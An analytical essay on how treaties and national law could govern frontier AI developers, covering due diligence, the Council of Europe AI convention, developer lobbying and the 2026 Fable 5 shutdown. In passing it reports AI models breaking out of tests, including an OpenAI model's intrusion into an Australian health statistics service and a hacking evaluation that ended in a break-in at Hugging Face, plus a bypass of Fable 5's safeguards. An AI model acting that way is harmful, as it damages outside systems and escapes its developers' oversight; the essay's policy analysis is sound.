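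It is unclear how far these environmental rulings apply to AI. The intrusion by an OpenAI model into Australia's health statistics service, for example, was not an act of the United States, but Australia could have argued that the United States failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Australia would have had to show that the harm was serious enough and that reasonable measures existed, although governments have not agreed on what those measures are. A treaty would help a lot because it could list them, such as licences, tests before release and incident reports.

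Even a clear duty of due diligence does not guarantee safety, because a state fulfills it by taking every reasonable measure, whether or not a developer then causes a disaster. In 2011 an international tribunal confirmed this for states that sponsor seabed mining companies, and acknowledged that some damage might therefore go uncompensated. A treaty could instead require a result, such as no training above the cap on a party's territory. Governments would find this duty harder to accept, because a state would be in breach as soon as a banned run took place, however hard it had tried to prevent the run.

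### One model, three countries

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in state A, a party to an AI treaty. It sets up a subsidiary in state B, a non-party, to train a model above the treaty's cap. The servers are also in B but belong to a cloud company from state C, another party to the treaty.

The treaty does not bind State B, so B cannot have breached it. B might have failed in its general duty of due diligence if the model later harmed other countries, but training a model does not by itself harm anyone. A and C are not responsible under the rule on aid or assistance either, because that rule requires the state receiving the help to have acted wrongfully, and B has not.

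What A and C owe depends on how the treaty defines their duty:

| What each party must do | A, home of the developer | C, home of the cloud company | How the developer could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop banned training on its own territory | No duty | No duty | Train in B |
| Also stop its own companies and their foreign subsidiaries | Must make the parent stop the subsidiary | No duty, since its company only rents out servers | Move the parent to a non-party |
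| Also stop its companies from supplying chips or computing power for banned training | Must make the parent stop the subsidiary | Must make the cloud company refuse | Find chips and servers that no party controls |

If states have only the first duty, a developer can avoid the treaty by relocating. The run still takes place, and no state has broken its commitments, even though everyone can see who is behind it.

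The second duty is stronger but harder to carry out. International law generally treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent, unless the separation is merely a device for fraud or evasion. A could still give orders to the parent, but B might resist. In 1965 the US government told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, which appointed a temporary administrator who completed the sale.

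The wording can also leave a gap by accident. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to banned activities abroad by "natural persons" of its nationality, a term that excludes companies. A similar clause in an AI treaty would not directly cover the subsidiary in B, though it would cover any engineers from A who went there to work on the model.

The third duty would do the most to prevent relocation, because a developer can register a new company in days but cannot easily replace advanced chips. It would also require A and C to share information, since the cloud company may not know its customer's parent company or how large the run will become.

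The treaty could also make several states liable for the same harm. In space law, a country counts as a launching state if it launches an object, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility. An injured country can claim full compensation from any launching state, even if the satellite belongs to someone else. A similar rule for AI would give both A and C a reason to refuse the run, though B would still be outside the treaty.

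A dispute over seabed mining closely resembles this example. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary for US permits to mine the international seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires an international authority to approve such mining. Canada is a party to the convention, but the United States is not. The mining ship belongs to Allseas, a company based in Switzerland, which is also a party. In July the authority asked its experts to look into possible breaches by companies that hold its contracts, but it had no power over the American permits.

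### What earlier treaties required of industry

Governments have brought private companies under security treaties before, with mixed results.

| Treaty | What it required of companies | How it reached them | Closest parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors | National authorities, then international inspectors | Checks on large, known data centres |
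| Draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | Declare some laboratories and plants and admit visitors | The same route, but it never took effect | Inspections that could expose training methods or weights |
| Nuclear safeguards | Keep records of nuclear material and admit inspectors | National regulators, which report to an international agency | Accounting for chips |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging case. Companies declare to their government any plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. They may also have to declare a plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. The government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to a selection of the plants. Companies can protect their secrets by agreeing with the inspectors on what to show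 them.

Major chemical manufacturers helped test these inspections before the treaty existed, and largely supported it. They did not sell chemical weapons and wanted the public to know it, and they stood to lose exports if their countries stayed out. AI developers might see incident reporting or safety tests in a similar way. A cap on training is different because it would limit the product they sell. The chemical inspections have worked mainly at sites that governments declare. Any party can request a surprise inspection of an undeclared site, but none had done so by 2025.

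The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no provision for inspections. Negotiators began working on a protocol to add them in 1995, and the 2001 draft would have required some laboratories and production plants to submit declarations and then receive visits. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that inspections would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Drug and biotechnology companies also feared losing commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, although many other governments, including American allies in Europe, wanted to continue negotiating from the draft.

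AI resembles biotechnology in that much of its value, such as a microbe or a model's weights, is easy to copy. But training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, while dangerous biology needs only small and fairly ordinary equipment. If developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips, AI will resemble biotechnology more closely. Inspectors would then have to visit many small sites, and they would learn more secrets but catch fewer violators.

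Nuclear safeguards are the best legal template. In Japan, for example, private utilities run most of the reactors. The utilities never had to sign a treaty, but they keep records of their nuclear material under Japanese law. The government reports the totals to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit the plants to check them. An AI treaty could treat chips in a similar way, although counting chips reveals less than measuring plutonium. Chesterman adds that nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and materials, while "AI" is a vague term for a wide range of uses.

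The political difference is larger. States without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The two governments with the most important AI developers have therefore never accepted the kind of inspection for their own nuclear industries that an AI treaty would need.

### Leaving regulation to each state

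The simplest design is for each party to regulate its own developers while the treaty sets minimum rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, sketch what those rules could be. A state would require licences for three things:

- developing and deploying any model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- being a company that trains such models, which would have to show good security and a record of following the rules
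- running a data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

Much of the control over developers would come from the data-centre licence, which would bar operators from renting computing power to unlicensed developers and require them to report customers that trained frontier models. With rules like these in both A and C, the developer in the earlier example would have struggled to find legal servers in either country. It could still have used the servers in B unless C also applied its rules to its companies abroad.

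This design keeps a developer's secrets away from international inspectors and, as Trager and colleagues point out, lets domestic regulators respond quickly to violations. Governments could also start without first creating an international inspectorate.

The main risk, as with a conditional treaty, is that each government judges its own companies and may go easy on a leading developer. Smaller countries may lack the experts to check a frontier developer. Developers could then move to wherever the rules were weakest in practice, even among the treaty's parties.

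### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, based on whether a state had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though its own courts would still impose any penalties.

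The idea comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating, and no Mexican airline, however careful, could add new routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in 2023. This is unfair to good companies, but it gives them a strong reason to want a competent regulator.

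Certification could also make enforcement easier to sustain. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, and each state would prefer others to make it. Under one version of the plan, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. The restrictions then apply by default, so it takes effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could unravel.

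The plan does not need a treaty, so a group of friendly states could start by agreeing on standards and putting the trade rules into their own laws, which might avoid a ratification fight in the US Senate. They could also share sensitive information with each other more easily than with rivals. But a group that left out China would not cover some of the most important developers.

Powerful states are the hardest to certify honestly. One model for the plan is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. In 2016 it found that the United States did not comply with its standard on disclosing who owns companies, but it never put the country on its lists. An AI organisation would face even more pressure, since it would need the support of the states with the most advanced developers. Trager and colleagues suggest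 that its board could reserve seats for these states, which would help persuade them to join but also give them influence over decisions about their own certificates.

Setting the standards could reveal secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, the organisation would need to know how efficient the best training methods are. If an American company made training ten times more efficient, reporting this to the organisation could also reveal it to the company's competitors. A state could recommend a new threshold without explaining why, but other states would be less likely to trust the recommendation.

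In the three-country example, state B would have no certificate, so the developer could not sell the new model in A or C, and B would struggle to buy more chips. That would probably discourage a company that wanted customers. It would do less to stop a developer building the model for its own research or for B's army, because that developer could succeed without exporting anything. The plan also covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

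### Taking frontier development out of private hands

A treaty could avoid having to control private developers by moving their most advanced work to a public or joint international project. Scholefield and colleagues describe several such proposals. Tolga Bilge would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues prefer to set the limit at a "tolerable" level of risk.

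Governments could also nationalise their own developers. Chesterman considers this conceivable if AI became so essential to security or the economy that ordinary oversight was no longer enough. He compares it with Britain's 1858 decision to dissolve the East India Company, which had governed much of India with its own army. Nationalisation would settle the question of attribution, because a state laboratory's conduct is the state's own. But rivals might see a national laboratory as a weapons programme, and the race between states would continue.

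A joint project could end that race, at least among its members, since they would all own the same model. The most serious objection is that it would concentrate power. Today a researcher who thinks a developer is reckless can leave for a competitor, and outsiders can compare companies' safety work. A monopoly would remove both checks. It would also create a single target for spies, and the host country might be able to seize the servers in a crisis. Majority voting would allow a bloc to use the technology against the other members, while giving each member a veto would allow any one of them to block the shutdown of a dangerous model.

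Supporters can reply that frontier AI already gives a few unelected company executives enormous power. A public body could at least publish its rules and answer to governments. But international organisations can be hard to hold to account. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the disease killed around 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity. The founders of an international AI laboratory could limit its immunity from the start, though its members might then worry about the cost of a disaster.

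The project might also be impossible to create. As Chesterman recounts, campaigners in the first half of the twentieth century wanted international bodies to control aviation and later atomic energy, and both efforts failed. The UN Charter provided for national forces that the Security Council could call on, under agreements that states were to negotiate "as soon as possible", but states have never concluded one. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused.

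AI would be harder in one respect because private companies already own the technology. Their models have passed the compute limits in these proposals, so a joint laboratory would have to take over existing businesses or persuade governments to close parts of them. Owners would demand compensation, and many researchers might not want to work for an international bureaucracy. Governments would also have to pay for data centres that investors now fund in the hope of profit.

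Rival states can share a large scientific project. The United States, China, Russia and the EU are building the ITER fusion reactor together in France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start operating in about ten years, but the current plan is for research to begin in 2034. Members can tolerate such delays because none of them expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from fusion in the meantime. A joint AI laboratory that moved this slowly would be safe only if nobody outside it could move faster, so its members would still need to detect and stop secret private projects.

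A smaller joint project could work on safety alone. Trager and colleagues see such research as a possible complement to certification, because its results could inform the standards. The project would be much easier to set up, since companies could keep their models and governments could keep their most valuable secrets. But it would have no power to stop a developer that ignored its findings.

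## How the Council of Europe's AI treaty treats companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to address the risks that companies create but lets the party decide how. This clause was among the hardest to agree on, even though most of the negotiators came from friendly democracies.

### Who negotiated it, and about what

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the convention between 2022 and March 2024 with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The non-members could speak but not vote. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry also attended as observers. China, India and Russia did not take part. GPPi (2026), the policy institute where Hoxtell works, thinks their absence could undermine the treaty's legitimacy outside Europe.

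The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must protect privacy, for example, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their human rights. According to the explanatory report, these duties apply existing human rights to AI and do not create new ones. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the convention's broad wording to a 2020 feasibility study, which favoured general principles because detailed duties might be premature, put states off joining and obstruct innovation.

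Parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty need to exchange information about serious risks only "as appropriate". They must also require testing before a system's first use where appropriate, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. The treaty is not designed for frontier risks and has no compute or capability threshold, licences or international inspectors. A December 2023 draft would have gone further by requiring parties to set up mechanisms for bans on certain uses. The draft also included a proposal to protect whistleblowers, which negotiators later dropped.

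The biggest gap for frontier AI is in Article 3(3) of the convention, which excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a frontier model and do much of its internal testing outside the convention's scope. According to the explanatory report, the design and development of a model that later becomes available should in principle comply too, but the model will already have been trained by then.

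OpenAI's hacking evaluation, which ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, would be a borderline case. The models were unreleased, so the convention would apply only if the test could have interfered with, for example, people's privacy. Damage to another company's servers might not be enough for it to apply.

### What Article 3 requires

If a company in a country that has ratified the convention develops a language model, the country's obligations depend on who uses the model and for what.

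| Activity | The country's duty under the convention |
|---|---|
| A welfare ministry uses the model to decide who gets benefits | Apply the convention |
| A contractor runs the benefits system for the ministry | Apply the convention |
| A bank uses the model to decide who gets loans | Address the risks, by means the country chooses |
| The developer trains its next model | None, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
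| An intelligence agency or its contractor uses the model to protect national security | Need not apply the convention, but must respect other international law |
| The army uses the model for national defence | None |

Article 3(1)(a) covers a ministry and any contractor acting on its behalf. Stoyanova shows that this follows the general rules of attribution, but notes that it is uncertain which companies count as acting on a ministry's behalf. A company that decides benefit claims for a ministry clearly does, but it is less clear whether a developer does when it sells the ministry a chatbot subscription.

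The bank comes under Article 3(1)(b), which works in four steps:

1. The country must address the risks and impacts of private companies' AI activities. It may not simply ignore them.
2. It chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures".
3. It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.
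4. Whatever it chooses, its existing human rights obligations continue to apply.

The explanatory report allows a country to meet this duty without new legislation, including through voluntary measures, so a government could argue that an industry code of conduct was enough. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because a country that applies the principles also has wide discretion over how to do so. But she argues that the clause gives states a positive duty to regulate companies, including by preventing harm, much as due diligence does. The clause therefore has legal content, though another government would struggle to prove a breach.

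The choice gives countries much of the flexibility that reservations give them in other treaties. The convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states, which can limit their commitments to fit their constitutional division of powers. If the United States used this reservation, the federal government would have to comply itself, but in areas that belong to the states it would only have to encourage a state such as California to follow.

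### National security and follow-up

The national-security exemption applies to companies as well as government agencies. It is limited to work related to protecting national security, so the convention would still apply when a hospital used a system shared by an intelligence agency. The convention also applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But it gives no outside body the power to check a government's claim that national security is involved. Most of the options in the December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, a word missing from the final text.

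Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years, and periodically after that, on how it has dealt with both public bodies and companies. Governments can use the conference to discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot inspect a company or fine a government. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave on three months' notice.

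Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at Bird & Bird, who think the lack of strict enforcement could limit the treaty's effect. Each party must also have an independent national body to oversee compliance. This body could matter more than the conference if the government gives it enough staff and power. Hoxtell expects that some small states may lack the resources for such a body and that some large ones may do the minimum.

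Courts may give the principles more force. Stoyanova thinks the principles could guide how human rights law develops, and Hoxtell notes that the European Court of Human Rights could draw on the convention when it interprets existing rights. That court's rulings bind Council of Europe members, but not the United States, Canada or Japan.

### How governments arrived at the clause

The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, and its secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory documents were not public. The history of the clause therefore has to come from published drafts, press reports and Hoxtell's seven interviews, whose subjects included officials and one representative each from civil society and industry. These sources agree on the main points but cannot show every concession.

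The first draft, published in June 2022, applied to public and private actors alike and gave people specific rights, such as human review. Negotiators had removed both features by July 2023. A month earlier, Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported an American-led push to exclude private companies.

Negotiators considered whether the convention should cover companies unless a party opted out, or cover only public bodies and their contractors unless a party opted in to covering other companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the opt-out because it matched the AI Act and because companies pose many of the risks. Civil-society groups opposed any exemption for companies.

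The United States insisted on the opt-in, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain. Hoxtell attributes the American position largely to domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. His officials could promise to control contractors and the government's own use of AI, but did not want to make commitments about other companies before Congress acted.

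The December 2023 draft still contained three options:

- cover public bodies and companies on the same terms
- cover public bodies fully and require "appropriate steps" for companies
- cover everyone, but let governments address the risks from companies "progressively"

By January 2024 the talks had stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain were threatening not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States had no vote, but as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out, the treaty would have less power and reach without its signature.

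The EU had less reason to hold out because the AI Act would regulate companies in its market whatever the convention required, and many member states, including Germany and France, preferred a broad membership to an ambitious text. The final version, agreed in March 2024, is closest to the draft's option of "appropriate steps". Washington got the freedom to choose how to address companies' risks, and the Commission got a requirement that each party address them and publicly declare how. Hoxtell adds that this compromise let the United States sign without openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

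Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. Neither label fits perfectly, because a party that declines to apply the principles to companies must still address the risks.

The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to include it because EU members control their own security policy. The United States eventually gave way, so each side got the exclusion it needed most, and the treaty has both gaps. A frontier AI treaty could lose much of its coverage in the same way, through a series of concessions that are each reasonable on their own.

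Companies played a fairly small part in the official talks. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but industry attendance at the main meetings fell sharply after the July 2023 draft. Hoxtell explains that American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, while companies in Europe would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, the EU was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified it, and the convention was not in force. Albania was the latest to sign, in June.

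None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name. Unless one does, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from the 15 non-EU Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four came in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

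Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declared how they would deal with private companies.

| | Choice for private companies | Means named in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | The AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | None |
| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures" | None |

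The EU's declaration is the most informative because it points to the AI Act, a law with fines. But eight days before ratification, negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as employment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The EU has therefore promised to apply the convention to companies partly through rules that do not yet apply to them.

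Norway promises more in its declaration than Ukraine does, but neither country names a law or regulator. Ukraine mostly repeats the convention's wording, so other governments cannot tell what it plans to do. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and Britain, do not have to declare their choice until they ratify.

### Did flexibility empty the treaty or make it possible?

Critics think the governments conceded too much. Before the final session, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that failing to protect people from companies' AI would give Big Tech a blank cheque. Afterwards, Karine Caunes of the AI regulation campaign group CAIDP said she was disappointed that the text did not fully cover privately deployed systems. Stoyanova's review of the drafts supports part of this criticism, since it shows that the concrete level of protection fell during the talks. But she does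 not think abstract wording necessarily weakens an obligation, because courts and governments can later specify what it requires.

Defenders of the convention's flexibility can point to the countries that signed it. The United States, which had made clear that it would not accept binding rules for companies, signed on the day the convention opened for signature. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Hoxtell compares the convention with the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, whose general principles have helped it stay relevant for more than two decades and spread well beyond Europe.

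So far, however, the convention's flexibility has attracted signatures, but no state has ratified it. Ratification is often slow, and North Macedonia, for one, still has to compare the convention with its existing laws, so the delay doesn't yet prove that the approach has failed. But GPPi considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators weakened the text partly to bring in the United States, which may never join, and the weaker wording now applies to everyone else.

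The easiest way for a party to tighten the rules later is to amend its own declaration and apply the principles to companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments, regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors and wanted member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified. The drafters also expected governments' approaches to develop over time. Ukraine could strengthen its promise by amending its declaration, but Norway could weaken its own just as easily.

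A formal amendment is much harder because every party has to accept it. Willing governments could negotiate a separate, stricter agreement on companies, but the most likely members, such as the EU and Norway, have already promised to apply the convention to companies, and the countries that resisted doing so could stay out.

Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but a country that did not help negotiate it can join only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it. China therefore cannot join yet, and any single party could block it later.

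In 2026 the Council of Europe also signed a cooperation agreement directly with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. Such an agreement might help when a company is willing to cooperate, but governments would still have to regulate companies that aren't.

The case for starting with flexible rules and tightening them later is reasonable for a human rights treaty, because governments and courts can often correct a discriminatory system after it has caused harm. The case is much weaker for frontier AI. Even if every party made Norway's choice, the convention would still exclude most training and all national defence. If a frontier treaty copied Article 3(1)(b), the United States could present its existing voluntary tests as "appropriate measures" and place no new limits on its developers.

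## The influence of developers over what states can agree

Companies largely stopped attending the Council of Europe's talks after July 2023, but the final treaty still lets each government decide what to ask of companies, so developers can evidently get terms they like without negotiating for them.

In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. *Silicon Sovereigns* applies the idea to companies and users. A developer could restrain itself but would lose profits, while users may want restraint but have almost no power individually. Governments are harder to place, because small states have good reasons to want rules but little ability to impose them, while larger ones can regulate but fear driving innovation elsewhere. Chesterman's 2026 essay on global AI governance gives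 more weight to the powers states still have over markets, chips and the companies themselves.

The claim has two parts, one about leverage and one about interest. The evidence from 2026 supports the second better than the first.

### Where developers' influence comes from

Governments find it hardest to match developers' technical knowledge. According to *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry has risen from about 20% two decades ago to around 70%. Kim (2026) argues in *Nobody's Blueprint* that governments that play no part in building a technology lose sight of where it is going. Chatham House adds that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

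For example, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, a discovery announced in December 2026. They told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the Americans and then confirmed it was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

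Government agencies were once years ahead of everyone else in code-breaking. More recently, two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the relevant knowledge, and the US National Security Agency reportedly asked them to pause their research (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). In a joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

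The companies came forward, so private knowledge does not have to stay secret. But they chose when and whom to tell, and the United States knew before its allies did. Under a treaty that limited dangerous capabilities, most parties would be in Britain's position, relying on another government to pass on what its developers had told it.

Developers also control infrastructure that a treaty would need. Cloud companies have records showing who trained what, and chipmakers know where they shipped their products. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call this structural power, meaning influence that comes from a company's position rather than its requests. That position can also work against the companies, since governments can easily watch the few factories that make advanced chips.

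Economic weight matters because governments may protect a valuable industry without being asked. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. By contrast, the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Barnett notes that large investments in data centres assume models will keep improving, so a cap on training would hurt investors and builders as well as developers. During negotiations over the AI Act, France and Germany successfully pushed for weaker requirements on the models that underlie many AI products, citing competitiveness. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both hoped to catch up with American developers.

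Of these sources of influence, the option to move is probably the weakest against a large market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Small countries have more reason to take such a threat seriously. But a treaty that included the United States, China and the main chip suppliers would leave a developer with few places to go. Companies' ability to play governments off against each other is therefore partly an argument for such a treaty.

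### Lobbying and elections

Developers exert influence most visibly through lobbying. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

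Donors from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that its rival, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

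| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against | $15 million for |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which relies on Public First's own account of its spending. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponents. Candidates who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in Congress.

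Spending did not reliably bring results elsewhere either. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the campaign.

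A treaty might be easier to lobby against than a popular domestic law, because few voters follow ratification debates and a minority of senators can block a treaty. Developers can also try to change public opinion. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics, and he worries that companies will use their own models to persuade people on a much larger scale.

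### The bill Anthropic circulated

Companies can influence a treaty long before negotiations begin by shaping domestic law. As the Council of Europe talks showed, American negotiators are reluctant to promise more than Congress has already agreed to. Whoever writes American AI law will therefore have a large say in what the United States can promise other countries.

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic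 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. No other agency could suspend a model's development or use. Outside evaluators would assess the developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

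Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members, one from each party, had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the bill in two important ways. It gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and made emergency shutdowns harder. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of offering to override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

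Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He made four main points:

- The company would narrow the section overriding state laws, so that states could, for example, still set standards for evaluators.
- Judges should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
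- The damage threshold came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider it.
- The draft already reflected the summer's incidents. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He also objected that the Hugging Face breach fell far below the damage threshold. Under the draft, OpenAI would apparently have had to report that breach, but it would not have given the government grounds to block the models.

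Anthropic had a reason beyond profit to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration had been in open conflict with the company for most of the year. Bullock acknowledges that emergency powers are the easiest part of such a law for a hostile president to abuse. But the imminent-risk threshold is a serious problem for a treaty, because a training run can exceed an agreed cap without posing an imminent risk to anyone. The United States would need a separate law to stop such a run. Cimino said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, but it is unclear how this fits with the reported ban on other agencies suspending a model.

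### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Four months before the draft became public, the US government showed that it could already shut down a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

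Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which raised fears that people could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

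On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default. The government approved a broad release about two weeks later.

Under the June order, developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but refused to publish it. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happens to those that refuse a request. In October, he noted in *The Many Open Questions…* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework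 covers.

### Could the same powers carry out a treaty?

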